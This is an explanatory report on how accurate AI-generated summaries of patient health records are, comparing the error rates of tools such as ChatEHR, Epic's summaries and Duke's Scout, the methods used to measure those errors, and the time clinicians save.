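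Shah and colleagues analysed 719 ChatEHR summaries that clinicians requested between 9 September and 1 December 2025. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, counted an average of 0.73 hallucinations (invented claims) and 1.60 inaccuracies (distorted claims) per summary, or 2.33 unsupported claims in all. The average for 447 summaries from the July 2025 pilot was 2.49, so the summaries did not become less accurate after the tool was opened to thousands more clinicians.

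About half of the 719 summaries had at most one unsupported claim, so the other half must have averaged roughly four. Shah and colleagues reviewed errors from the pilot by hand and found that common ones included mixed-up laboratory values and vital signs. The model also sometimes misidentified the purpose of a set of tests, for example by taking a lung investigation for a heart one.

Distortions are harder to spot than inventions, even when the summary cites its sources. A reader who checks an invented appointment will find no record of it. But the source for "moderate aortic stenosis" would be a real cardiology note about the right patient and valve, and only someone who read it closely would notice that it uses a different word for the severity.

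### Old plans, wrong order and wrong people

A summary can also repeat outdated information. An emergency physician finishing a shift wrote that a patient was waiting for laboratory results and advice from psychiatry. Later in the same note, the final plan was that the patient was safe to go home. GPT-4 gave the handover plan as the final one. Another summary advised a patient to arrange a colonoscopy that was already booked, and a third recorded a dose of acetaminophen that a doctor had ordered but nobody had given.

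These mistakes came from single notes of about 800 words, so the length of the record can't explain them. The timing of a draft can also cause omissions. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that in a Stanford pilot of discharge drafts, many missing items were events that happened after the software wrote its overnight draft.

The ChatEHR errors that were reviewed by hand often involved the order of events, and some named the wrong person as having done something. Naming the wrong person can matter as much as giving the wrong date. If a summary states that a cardiologist stopped a blood thinner, the next doctor will assume there was a medical reason. If the patient actually stopped taking it because of the cost, the next doctor should probably try to restart it. Shah and colleagues list handling time and attributing facts among their unsolved problems.

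### Mistakes already in the chart

A summary can match the record and still be wrong about the patient if the record contains errors. Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York planted false statements in medical text to see whether language models would accept them. Eyal Klang, Mount Sinai's chief of generative AI, concluded that models can accept confident medical language as true even when it is clearly wrong, and that a claim's style can influence them more than its accuracy (quoted in HIT Consultant, 2026).

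This is a weakness, though it is less clear what a summary tool should do about it. A model that overruled the chart whenever it conflicted with general medical knowledge would also "correct" unusual facts that were true. ChatEHR's instructions forbid overruling the chart, so a model that follows them will repeat mistakes in the notes. A tool that points out conflicts within the record could catch the pasted blood thinner, but not a mistake that nothing else in the chart contradicts.

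None of the error rates here include mistakes of this type, because the people and programs counting errors treated the source text as true. Such mistakes may also increase as hospitals save more AI-written text. If a discharge letter with an invented diagnosis goes into the record, the next summary can cite the letter as evidence.

### Seven flagged claims in a summary

Bodanki and colleagues measured IP Insights' accuracy by splitting each summary into single claims and checking them with an AI detector. They built and tested the detector on 35 summaries, and it agreed with physicians on 96.95% of 295 claims. They then ran it on the other 671 summaries, where it flagged 11.79% of 40,452 claims, or about seven of the roughly 60 claims in an average summary.

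Yesil Science calls the flagged claims "fabricated", which may be too strong. If the tool's errors resemble ChatEHR's, many will be distortions of something real. The rate also doesn't show how serious the errors were, because a slightly wrong date counts as much as a wrong diagnosis. Still, seven flagged claims per summary is a lot, especially as a clinician who spent ten seconds checking each of the 60 claims would need ten minutes.

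The summaries were also inconsistent. When Bodanki and colleagues compared 385 pairs of regenerated summaries, 32.7% of the pairs were identical in wording and 37.9% were identical in meaning. The typical difference could be only a detail or two, because a long summary has many chances to differ. If each of 60 claims independently had a 98.4% chance of coming out the same, only about 38% of pairs would match completely. Even so, two doctors on the same ward might be working from different details.

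In a survey of clinicians, 97.8% found the tool easy to use, 46.1% used it frequently and 45.3% expected it to make them more efficient. The survey also found that 45.9% were comfortable relying on the output with little verification, which is worryingly high given an average of seven flagged claims in each summary. Yesil Science instead considers 45.9% low and takes it as evidence of distrust.

### Physicians' own summaries

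Physicians make mistakes too, so the fair question is whether the AI makes more. The most careful comparison is *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), from the University of California, San Francisco. The researchers had GPT-4 Turbo write the narrative part of the discharge summary for 100 hospital stays of three to six days. Hospital physicians then checked the AI's version and the original physician's version against all the notes from the stay, without knowing which was which. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* reports these averages:

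| Errors per summary | GPT-4 Turbo | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 1.75 | 0.86 |
| Inaccuracies | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Hallucinations | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| All errors | 2.91 | 1.82 |

The AI's summaries contained about 60% more errors than the physicians', mostly because they left out twice as much. The difference in hallucinations was small enough to be due to chance, and some of the physicians' "hallucinations" were probably true, since a doctor may know something about a patient that isn't in the notes. Reviewers rated overall quality about equally, at 3.67 out of 5 for the AI's summaries and 3.77 for the physicians', and found the AI's more concise.

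They also judged the AI's summaries more likely to cause harm, at 0.84 against 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 7. Both averages are below the level for minor distress or inconvenience, but a few errors could have caused permanent harm. The AI made six of these, five of them omissions, and the physicians made five, all omissions. The study excluded any stay with more than 31,000 tokens of notes because of GPT-4's limits at the time, so the comparison does not cover long and complicated stays.

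Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, ran a larger comparison in April 2025 at a university hospital in Groningen, the Netherlands. Epic's discharge tool, running on GPT-4o, wrote Dutch summaries for 292 patients who also had a physician-written one. Two clinicians rated each pair without knowing who had written which. The median total score was 14 out of 15 for both. Physicians did better on completeness and the AI on conciseness, and the two were level on correctness.

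Both clinician reviewers nevertheless said they would trust the physician's letter for routine use in 95.5% of cases and the AI's in 85.3%. Both rejected the AI's letter in nine cases and the physician's in none. Twenty of the AI's letters scored 2 or less out of 5 for completeness, and half of these left out the course of the illness, which a discharge letter is mainly meant to describe.

The reviewers reported no hallucinations, but this is weak evidence that there were none, because they did not have the patients' charts and so could not catch a false statement that was plausible. They could compare the two letters, so they might notice a fact that only the physician had included, but not one that both had missed. The AI's letters averaged 124 words and the physicians' 204, which probably explains why the AI did better on conciseness and worse on completeness.

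*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) studied Epic's AI drafts for 100 general medicine admissions at NYU Langone Health in New York. Senior physicians flagged more inaccuracies in summaries that began as AI drafts than in those residents wrote themselves, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*. Asgari and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that doctors' own consultation notes contain on average at least one error and four omissions, so an error-free summary is not a realistic standard for AI or doctors.

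All these comparisons concern documents that physicians have to write anyway. The summary that appears before a clinic visit usually has no human-written equivalent. Without it, a physician would spend a few minutes skimming the chart, so a summary that omits two facts may still be more useful than the three notes the physician had time to open. The studies here don't compare summaries with skimming.

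### Why the rates can't be ranked

Published error rates range from 1.47% to 47%, but the studies measured such different things that ranking the tools by these rates would mean very little.

| Tool or model | What it summarised | Who counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic IP Insights (2026) | Notes from a hospital stay | AI detector | 11.79% of claims flagged |
| ChatEHR (late 2025) | Data that clinicians selected | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.33 unsupported claims per summary |
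| Epic with GPT-4o, Groningen (April 2025) | Notes from a hospital stay | Clinicians without the chart | 6.8% of summaries very incomplete |
| Epic with GPT-4, San Diego (2024) | Notes that physicians selected | Physicians' free comments | 46 comments on missing facts, 5 on wrong ones |
| GPT-4 Turbo, San Francisco (2024) | Notes from a short hospital stay | Physicians with the notes | 2.91 errors per summary, omissions included |
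| GPT-4, San Francisco (2023 model) | One emergency note | Physicians with the note | 42% of summaries with a hallucination, 47% with an omission |
| Asgari and colleagues' pipeline (2025) | Transcript of a consultation | Doctors with the transcript | 1.47% of note sentences hallucinated, 3.45% of transcript sentences omitted |

ChatEHR made 2.33 errors per summary and IP Insights about seven, but we can't compare their error rates per claim because Shah and colleagues don't report how many claims ChatEHR's summaries contained. IP Insights' summaries had about 60 each. If ChatEHR's averaged 20, its error rate would be about 12%, the same as IP Insights'. If they averaged 100, it would be 2.3%, a fifth as high. A tool can also make fewer errors per summary just by writing less, but it would then omit more, and neither count includes omissions.

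Even within one study, percentages can mislead if they are shares of different things. Asgari and colleagues' omission rate is a little over twice their hallucination rate, but the omission rate is a share of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, while the hallucination rate is a share of the 12,999 sentences in the finished notes. On average, the model left out 3.8 relevant sentences per note and wrote 0.4 that contained hallucinations, a ratio of about nine to one.

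The rates of 11.79% for IP Insights and 1.47% for Asgari and colleagues' system also do not show that IP Insights was eight times less accurate. The first is a rate per claim and the second a rate per sentence. A sentence counts as hallucinated if any claim in it is, so the rate per sentence should normally be higher. The gap therefore has to come from something else, such as the model, the checking or the task. A transcript of one consultation covers one conversation in order, while hospital notes have many authors and a good deal of pasted text.

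Error rates also change with the prompt. Asgari and colleagues ran 18 experiments, each on 25 consultations. Rewriting the prompt cut major hallucinations from four to one and major omissions from 24 to 10. Having the model first extract the facts from the transcript raised major hallucinations from four to 25 and major omissions from 24 to 47. An error rate measured for one version of a product may therefore not hold after the vendor's next update, even if the underlying model stays the same.

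A hospital choosing between two products would therefore need to run both on the same charts and have the same reviewers count the same kinds of error. The reviewers would need the full record, because otherwise they would miss many omissions.

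## How the accuracy of a summary is measured

Published error rates differ partly because researchers count errors in different ways. Automatic scores take seconds to compute, but the simplest don't distinguish true statements from false ones. A physician can check whether each statement is true, but this takes about ten minutes even when the notes are short, and a second physician may disagree.

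### Word-overlap scores

The simplest automatic scores compare the AI's summary with a reference summary that a clinician wrote from the same notes. ROUGE-1 is the share of words in the reference that also appear in the AI's version. ROUGE-2 is the same measure for pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order. BLEU and METEOR also measure overlap between the two texts.

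Suppose the reference summary reads "The cardiologist stopped the blood thinner in February." A summary that replaces "stopped" with "started" reverses the meaning but still matches seven of the eight words, so its ROUGE-1 score is 0.875. "Anticoagulation discontinued two months ago" would be accurate if written in April, but it scores zero because it shares no words with the reference.

BERTScore, a newer measure, compares numerical representations of the meanings of words in the summary and the reference, so it gives credit for synonyms. It still measures only how similar the two texts are, so a summary can score highly even if it gets a crucial word wrong.

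*Evaluating Medical Text Summaries Using Automatic Evaluation Metrics and LLM-as-a-Judge Approach* (Vasilev, Raznitsyna and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic scores with experts' grades. Six small open models each summarised 30 patient records for a radiologist about to read an abdominal CT scan, and experts graded the 180 summaries. All the scores correlated poorly with the experts' grades, though BERTScore did better than the others. These scores are also hard to use for pre-visit summaries, which usually have no human-written reference.

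### Rating forms for physicians

Physicians can instead read the notes and grade the summary on a form. One such form, the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument (PDSQI-9), has nine items, most scored from 1 to 5. In *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument*, Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025) adapted it from an older form for grading doctors' notes and added items on citations and stigmatising language. Several of the developers work at Epic.

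The table shows how well physicians agreed on each item, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| Item | What the summary should do | Agreement (alpha) |
|---|---|---|
| Cited | Include appropriate citations | 0.765 |
| Succinct | Be brief and avoid repetition | 0.663 |
| Thorough | Cover every issue that matters for the patient | 0.421 |
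| Organized | Help the reader follow the course of the illness | 0.400 |
| Accurate | Contain no incorrect information | 0.394 |
| Useful | Give relevant information or analysis | 0.348 |
| Synthesized | Show an understanding of the patient's condition that could support a care plan | 0.308 |
| Comprehensible | Be clear and unambiguous | 0.146 |
| Stigmatizing | Avoid stigmatising language (yes or no) | Unanimous on 87% of summaries |

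Croxford and colleagues needed summaries of very different quality to test the form, so they made some deliberately bad. They took 200 patients with three to five earlier notes each. GPT-4o summarised the notes of 100 patients, and two small open models summarised those of 50 each. The small models' prompts contained only instructions to make mistakes, such as inventing facts or leaving them out. Seven physicians then gave 779 ratings.

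The form easily separated the best summaries from the deliberately bad ones, but two commercial products would differ by much less. Thoroughness scores fell as the notes got longer (correlation −0.31), even though the median input was only 2,971 words, about a twentieth of the length of the median emergency chart in Wisconsin.

Croxford and colleagues report high overall reliability, with an intraclass correlation of 0.867, where 1 is perfect. That figure is for the average score of five physicians. The reliability of a single physician follows from a standard formula, *r* / (*k* − (*k* − 1)*r*), where *r* is the reliability of the average and *k* is the number of raters. With *r* = 0.867 and *k* = 5, it is about 0.57, close to the overall alpha of 0.575. The same calculation gives 0.43 for the accuracy item alone. A hospital that has one physician grade each summary should expect the single-physician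 figures.

Alpha may exaggerate the disagreement on some items. At least half the accuracy scores were 5, and when most scores are the same, a few differences lower alpha a lot. According to CU Anschutz's *Evaluating AI in Clinical Summarization*, the developers also accepted one rater giving a 4 and another a 5, but treated a 1 against a 5 as a breakdown.

Other rating studies show similar problems. Deschepper et al. (2026) found that high agreement on discharge summaries came partly from layout questions, which raters nearly always answered "yes", and that raters agreed less about the content. In *Automated Brief Hospital Course Summarization in Cardiac Surgery*, 15 surgeons rated summaries, and the confidence interval for their agreement on completeness had a lower bound of 0.25.

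Small and colleagues at NYU Langone took a more practical approach and measured how much editing a resident had to do to make a draft complete, concise, cohesive and free of invented facts. This measures the work a bad draft creates, but a resident short of time will fix only the errors they notice.

### Checking claims one at a time

A low score for accuracy doesn't show which statement was wrong. Checking each claim against the record, as Bodanki and colleagues did for Epic's inpatient tool, does. The result is the factual precision:

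factual precision = supported claims ÷ all claims in the summary

*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 77-year-old man with an infected bile duct. His AI-written summary contained 30 claims, and the record supported 27 of them, so the factual precision was 90%. One of the other three claims gave septic shock as the reason he was put on a ventilator, but the nurses' notes showed that doctors had intubated him for a procedure. Another mentioned a heart muscle disease that the checker couldn't find in the record, and the third mentioned vomiting, which did not appear in the notes the checker retrieved.

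The summary also mentioned that doctors planned a second procedure on the bile duct in four weeks. If the model had left this out, precision would have been 26 out of 29, or 89.7%, which is almost unchanged. If it had also left out the three faulty claims, precision would have been 100%, even though the next doctor would not have known about the procedure.

Finding omissions requires recall instead:

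factual recall = important facts in the summary ÷ important facts in the record

The second number can't be calculated from the summary alone, because someone has to read the record and decide which of its facts are important. Clinicians will differ about that.

Precision also depends on how finely the software splits the text. Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025), in *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, cite earlier work showing that some language models extract up to 2.6 times as many facts per sentence as others. For example, if the software splits a summary into 60 claims and finds seven errors, the error rate is 11.7%. If it splits the same summary into 156 claims and still finds seven errors, the rate is 4.5%.

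Splitting a summary into claims can create errors too. One summary in Chung and colleagues' study listed several tests, including a heart ultrasound, and then several conditions that the tests had ruled out. The software turned this into the claim that the heart ultrasound showed no infection around the eye, which that test can't show.

### How VeriFact checks a summary

VeriFact, which Chung and colleagues built at Stanford, automates this kind of checking. It splits the summary into statements, either whole sentences or single claims. It splits all the patient's other notes the same way and stores the pieces in a database as facts. For each statement in the summary, it searches the database by meaning and by wording, ranks the results and keeps up to 50 facts, each with its date, note type and author type.

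A language model then compares the statement with those facts and gives one of three verdicts, with an explanation. "Supported" means that the record fully backs the statement, "not supported" means that the record contradicts it or backs only part of it, and "not addressed" means that the record doesn't mention it. In Chung and colleagues' main tests, the model was Llama 3.1 70B, which a hospital can run on its own computers.

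To check the verdicts, Chung and colleagues took 100 patients from MIMIC-III. Each patient had two accounts of the same hospital stay, one by the original doctor and one by Llama. The team split these accounts into 13,290 statements, and three clinicians judged each one. This took 25 clinicians 1,618 hours, or about 16 hours per patient. The majority vote became the reference answer. When all three gave different verdicts, two more physicians judged the statement, and if they disagreed, a further physician helped settle it. In August 2026, Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues released the final version of the dataset, *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC*, with 13,070 statements.

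These are the first version's results for the AI-written accounts:

| Type of statement | Clinicians' agreement with each other | VeriFact's best agreement with the reference answers |
|---|---|---|
| Single claims | 88.5% | 88.8% |
| Whole sentences | 84.7% | 92.7% |

On single claims, VeriFact was only 0.3 points ahead of clinicians. Chung and colleagues suggest that it is better at fact-checking than the average clinician, but they compare VeriFact's 92.7% on whole sentences with clinicians' 88.5% on single claims. HLTH (2026) reports the same comparison for the journal version, with VeriFact at 93.2%.

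Even that comparison favours VeriFact, because matching a consensus is easier than matching another individual. If each statement is either supported or not, and clinicians make mistakes independently and are each right 94% of the time, two of them will agree only about 88.7% of the time (0.94² + 0.06²), because either can be wrong. By this rough calculation, a typical clinician would match the right answer on about 94% of single claims, well above VeriFact's 88.8%. For whole sentences, the equivalent figure is about 92%, roughly level with VeriFact's.

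The clinicians disagreed most about possible errors. At least one clinician chose "not supported" for 3,402 of the 13,290 statements, and agreement on those was only 31% to 34%. When two clinicians agree and the third differs, one of the three possible pairs agrees, or 33%. This suggests that most of the 3,402 were split votes, and that the three clinicians rarely all spotted the same error. Any test of an error detector is affected by this disagreement, because it treats the majority verdict as correct.

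VeriFact was also less accurate on the doctors' own accounts, which included facts from conversations and from notes missing from the database. Its agreement with the reference answers was 79.2% on single claims, even when Chung and colleagues combined the two negative verdicts. It could also find no support for a clinician's correction to an AI draft if the correction came from something the patient said. VeriFact also treats the record as true, so it would accept the outdated blood thinner entry if its search found only the surgeon's pasted note.

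### Checking for missing facts

MedFactEval, another Stanford method, measures recall by having a physician decide in advance which facts a summary must include. Grolleau and colleagues studied 30 patients who had stayed in hospital for two to 14 days. Senior physicians chose three key facts from each patient's original discharge summary, such as a new diagnosis, a change of treatment or an essential follow-up. They could accept, edit or reject facts suggested by a language model.

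Ten language models then act as a jury. Each judges whether the AI's summary includes a given fact, and the majority verdict counts. They vote separately on whether the summary contradicts the fact. In one case, the jury flagged a summary that described a patient as starting the blood thinner apixaban, when doctors had switched the patient to it from another blood thinner. The next doctor would want to know why they had switched.

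To test the jury, seven physicians judged whether the 90 key facts appeared in two sets of AI summaries. Grolleau and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters agree on 90% of cases and would agree on 50% by guessing, kappa is 80%. For summaries by GPT-4o, the jury's kappa with the physicians' majority was 81% (95% confidence interval 66% to 92%), while a single physician's kappa with the other six averaged 67%. For the other set of summaries, by DeepSeek-R1, the jury's kappa was 75%, only 2 points higher than a single physician's.

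Physicians can disagree about whether a fact is in a summary because many of the key facts have several parts. One was that the patient went home on drugs to prevent clots and with a haemoglobin of 9. A summary that mentions the drugs but not the haemoglobin contains half of this fact, but the physicians had to mark it either "present" or "absent".

GPT-4o included 48% of the key facts when it was given all the notes in one prompt, and 65% with MedAgentBrief, a method that writes a draft and then revises it with each remaining note in date order.

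But the test checks only three facts per patient, so a summary can get full marks even if it leaves out a penicillin allergy that the physician didn't choose. The physicians also took the key facts from the original discharge summary, so the test can't reveal anything that the discharge summary's writer overlooked. Only five of the 90 facts were follow-up actions, which GPT-4 tended to invent when it summarised emergency notes.

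### False alarms from LLM judges

VeriFact and MedFactEval rely on LLM judges, which are language models that grade another model's output. The main advantage of these judges is speed. *Artificial Authority*, a review of LLM judges in healthcare, describes one that filled in the PDSQI-9 form in 22 seconds, compared with about ten minutes for a physician. The judge's scores agreed well with physicians' scores (intraclass correlation 0.818).

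A judge can show good agreement on overall quality and still miss individual errors. Vasilev and colleagues tried two small models as judges, and each found only two of the nine hallucinations that experts had identified in one model's summaries. One judge, a smaller version of the model that wrote the summaries, rated them higher for relevance and completeness than the other judge did.

Other judges flag too much. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) tested a judge on AI notes from 100 consultations. When the judge accepted only what the transcript stated outright, it flagged 35.2% of the content as hallucinated, while clinicians flagged 10.4%. When its instructions allowed reasonable medical inferences, it flagged 9.1%. That is close to the clinicians' rate, but the judge and the clinicians could have flagged different statements.

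Clinicians who rate summaries don't always allow inferences. In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer*, the physicians on one call said that a patient had cirrhosis and was confused, and the model wrote that the patient had hepatic encephalopathy, which is confusion caused by liver disease. The raters marked this as a hallucination because nobody on the call had said it, although they did not report it as inaccurate. Researchers therefore have to decide how to treat inferences before they start counting errors.

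Duke's check of its own judge shows how much false alarms can change an error rate. Gao and colleagues used a modified version of VeriFact, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, on Scout's answers to 70 tasks. It flagged 27 hallucinations and 24 inaccuracies. The researchers then checked every claim by hand in the answers for five patients:

| Judge's verdict | Claims | Correct verdicts | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
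| Supported | 170 | 170 | 0 |
| Unsupported | 17 | 6 | 11 |
| Total | 187 | 176 | 11 |

The judge counted errors in 17 of 187 claims (9.1%), and a hand check reduced this to 6 (3.2%). Two of those six claims were true but lacked a proper citation, so only four (2.1%) were wrong. Some of the four repeated old information that later notes contradicted, and others put symptoms in the wrong category.

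In several of the false alarms, the judge missed evidence that Scout had correctly cited. In others, it marked a fair paraphrase as inaccurate or flagged the omission of something the question didn't ask for.

The judge agreed with the human reviewers on 176 of 187 claims (94.1%), yet about two-thirds of the claims it flagged as errors were true. When errors are rare, a judge that wrongly flags even a small share of the many true claims can produce more false flags than correct ones. A high agreement rate therefore does not show that a flagged claim is likely to be wrong.

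If the same share of all 51 flags was correct, the 70 answers contained about 18 real errors. But 17 flags is a small sample, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 62%, which would mean between 7 and 31 errors. The judge missed no errors among the 170 claims it accepted, but its true miss rate could still plausibly be as high as about 1.8%. ChatEHR's figure of 2.33 unsupported claims per summary may also include false alarms, but Duke's correction can't be applied to it because Stanford used a different judge.

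A larger check of AI answers about heart disease guidelines, which involved no patient records, also produced many false alarms. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), 284 of 606 flags were real hallucinations and 235 were the checker's mistakes. Most of the rest were answers that matched another source or another version of a guideline. Of the items flagged in all four arms, 56.4% were real hallucinations, compared with 26% of those flagged in only one, so repeating a check can help reviewers decide what to read first.

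Some studies report possible errors that software has flagged but no physician has reviewed. *CuraView* (2026) used a detector that flagged 45 of 154 sentences (29%) in discharge summaries written by a small medical model, and the paper describes this rate as a screening estimate. Many rates in product evaluations are also screening estimates.

### How far the Epic figure could move

Bodanki and colleagues' detector flagged 11.79% of the claims in Epic's inpatient summaries. It had agreed with physicians on 96.95% of 295 test claims, so it disagreed on nine, or 3.05%. How much this matters depends on which way the detector was wrong:

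true error rate = flagged rate − false alarms + missed errors

where each term is a share of all claims. If all the disagreements were false alarms, the true rate would be 11.79% − 3.05%, or 8.7%. If all of them were missed errors, it would be 14.8%. For an average summary with about 60 claims, that is between five and nine errors instead of seven.

The range should be wider, because it is based on only nine disagreements. The true disagreement rate could plausibly be as high as 5.7%, and the error rate could then be from 6.1% to 17.5%. The detector might also disagree with physicians more often on new summaries than on the 35 that Bodanki and colleagues used to build and test it. Even an error rate of 6.1% would mean nearly four errors in a typical summary.

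Duke's correction was much larger, cutting the error rate by about two-thirds. The Epic rate would fall that far only if the detector were wrong more often than its test suggests. If 3.05% of all claims were false alarms, these would make up about a quarter of the flags.

### How serious an error is

A factual precision score gives every error the same weight. When Asgari and colleagues checked consultation notes, they classed about 44% of the hallucinations as major, compared with about 17% of the omissions. Counting all errors equally would therefore understate the danger of each hallucination.

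*Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* used a finer scale of harm, adapted from one by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, and two physicians reviewed each summary. The AI's summaries averaged 0.84 out of 7, but sets of summaries with the same average can carry very different risks. A hundred summaries would average 0.84 if 84 of them scored 1, or if 12 scored 7, and the rest scored 0. The second set would be far more dangerous, so a study should also report how many summaries reached each level.

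In Duke's trial of Scout, physicians scored accuracy from 0 to 10. A score of 8 meant no clinically significant errors, and a 7 meant an error of moderate clinical relevance. The difference between 8 and 7 is therefore especially important for safety, but an average score doesn't show how many answers scored below 8.

Gao and colleagues also had the LLM judge grade the harm from the errors it flagged, and it rated none as harmful enough to cause even moderate harm. This result is reassuring but weak evidence, because most of the flags that people checked were wrong. The judge also started from the claims in Scout's answers, which is a poor way to find omissions.

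Physicians can disagree about harm as well as about facts. TechTarget reported that during a ten-week Stanford pilot of MedAgentBrief, a physician graded one summary as likely to cause moderate harm, but two adjudicators decided that it posed no risk. The first physician may have overestimated the risk, or may have known something about the patient that the adjudicators didn't. Publishing only the final grade hides such disagreements, so studies should publish each reviewer's grade too.

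## What clinicians gain and whether they catch the errors

Hospitals expect clinicians to save time with AI summaries and also to correct the mistakes in them. These aims conflict because checking a summary reduces the time it saves. Several trials have measured the savings, but there is much less evidence on how many mistakes clinicians catch.

### Faster work in a controlled trial

Duke's trial of Scout is the best evidence so far that a tool of this kind speeds up work with patient records. Seven senior physicians from different specialties each designed a realistic task, such as preparing a case for a tumour board, where specialists discuss a cancer patient's treatment, and picked ten patients whose charts they knew. Gao and colleagues then recruited 20 people who routinely did similar work but did not already know the patients: seven senior physicians, three trainee doctors, three advanced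 practice providers, and seven nurses and other staff, such as transplant coordinators.

In this crossover trial, each participant completed five cases with Scout and five with the health record alone, for a total of 200 cases. The order of the two conditions was randomly assigned. The physician who had designed the task scored the work without knowing who had done it or whether they had used Scout.

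A typical case took 9.67 minutes with the record alone and 6.03 minutes with Scout, a reduction of 37.6% (95% confidence interval 31.1% to 43.5%). These times include typing the request and waiting for the answer. Participants also rated how demanding the work was on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire scored from 0 to 100. The average rating fell from 32.8 to 24.1, mainly because the work took less effort and concentration and felt less rushed. Frustration hardly changed, which Gao and colleagues attributed to the strain of checking the output and adjusting to a new way of working.

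The study also tested for non-inferiority, which means that a new method is not worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance, here half a point on scales from 0 to 10. Work done with Scout scored 0.05 points higher for relevance (95% confidence interval −0.33 to 0.43), 0.20 higher for accuracy (−0.20 to 0.61) and 0.84 higher for completeness (0.44 to 1.24). All three intervals lie above −0.5, so it was non-inferior on each measure.

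Average accuracy can rise even if a few answers contain bad errors. If Scout had improved 95% of the answers by half a point and made the other 5% worse by five points, average accuracy would have risen by about 0.2 points, the gain the trial found.

Although the graders found the work as good or better with Scout, participants thought they had done slightly worse, by 4.8 points out of 100. Gao and colleagues suggest this may be because digging through a chart makes people familiar with it, and because participants had only a training video and a 30-minute meeting to prepare them. Their doubts may have been useful, since someone who isn't sure of an answer has a reason to check it.

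The savings may not carry over to ordinary practice. Duke tested its own tool in its own health system, and only one physician graded each task. The participants also didn't know the patients, so they had more to read than a doctor seeing a familiar patient would. However, Gao and colleagues argue that the gain in practice could be larger, because they designed the cases to take about 5 to 15 minutes, and some real tasks, such as filling in a long registry form, take much longer.

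### Felt savings and measured savings

Clinicians often overestimate how much time AI summaries save them. In Stanford's pilot of MedAgentBrief, which ran for ten weeks from August 2025, 11 physicians on a 24-bed unit received an email each morning with a draft discharge summary for each of their patients, which they could use, edit or ignore. The unit discharged 384 patients during the pilot, and the physicians used the AI's text for 57% of them. According to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*, over 65% of the physicians felt that they were saving time, and nearly a third estimated that they saved more than 15 minutes per summary.

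Logs from the record system showed a much smaller saving. The median time on a discharge summary fell from 10.7 to 7.8 minutes, a difference of 2.9 minutes that could be due to chance. A perceived saving of 15 minutes would be longer than the original median time. Only seven physicians had earlier data for comparison, and five of them got faster.

However, the logs covered only the time spent in the discharge summary itself, so they may not include all the time saved. In Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026), April Liang, a Stanford physician who worked on the study, estimates that one summary takes her 15 to 30 minutes, which probably includes reading the chart. The logs would also exclude any time physicians spent reading the emailed drafts, which would make the true saving smaller.

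The researchers conclude that the main benefit is mental relief, because revising a draft feels easier than starting from a blank page. Average burnout scores fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4. The average started above and ended below 1.33, which epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026) gives as the usual cutoff for clinically significant burnout. But the pilot had no comparison group, and only ten physicians answered the survey. Two of them had higher burnout scores after the pilot, and three had a higher mental workload. The researchers also warn that the relief could disappear if hospitals respond by giving each doctor more patients.

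Some benefits don't appear in a time log. Liang found the drafts most helpful for complex patients whom she had met shortly before they went home. One draft drew attention to a patient's anaemia, which wasn't central to the hospital stay but which the primary care doctor needed to know about.

Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, found a similar gap between physicians' impressions and their measured performance. Their software pulled specified details from the earlier notes of patients admitted with heart failure and combined them into a summary, with references to the source notes at the end. Eight physicians each answered 19 questions about each of eight patients, sometimes with the summary and sometimes with the record alone. They averaged 9.45 minutes with the summary and 10.30 without it, a difference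 small enough to be due to chance. Accuracy was also about the same, at 86.7% with the summary and 88.1% without. Yet seven of the eight said the summaries would save them time.

Physicians who relied more on the summary finished faster, but this may be because they relied on it more when the case was simple. Scout may have saved more time in Duke's trial because it wrote an answer to the exact task, whereas physicians had to search the fixed layout of the heart-failure summaries for each answer.

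Correcting errors can also take as much effort as a draft saves. *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology* describes a pilot in which GPT-4o drafted breast cancer patients' histories from PDF records. Clinicians had to correct errors in 40% of cases and judged the draft not thorough enough in 45%. The pilot did not clearly show that the tool reduced their mental workload.

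### Summaries that clinicians stop opening

The largest of these trials tested a summary that clinicians don't have to ask for. The University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) randomly assigned 284 outpatient clinicians to work with or without Epic's chart summaries for 90 days in early 2026. Chin, Zhu and colleagues posted the results on medRxiv in August, and Yesil Science's *Clinicians reject AI tool despite lower burnout* (2026) reports the main figures. Epic's tool wrote 74,474 summaries, and clinicians interacted with 14.2% of them. The monthly share fell from 21.5% in the first month to 10.5% in the third. The tool saved a negligible 1.2 seconds per encounter.

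Burnout scores nevertheless fell by 0.20 points on a 4-point scale among the clinicians with the tool, and their task load, the sum of four ratings from 0 to 100, fell by 27.4 points out of 400. Four of the same researchers had earlier tested two ambient documentation tools, which cut scores on the same kind of scale by 39.9 and 31.7 points, according to *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*. It is odd that summaries clinicians mostly ignored reduced task load by more than two-thirds as much as software that writes their notes for them.

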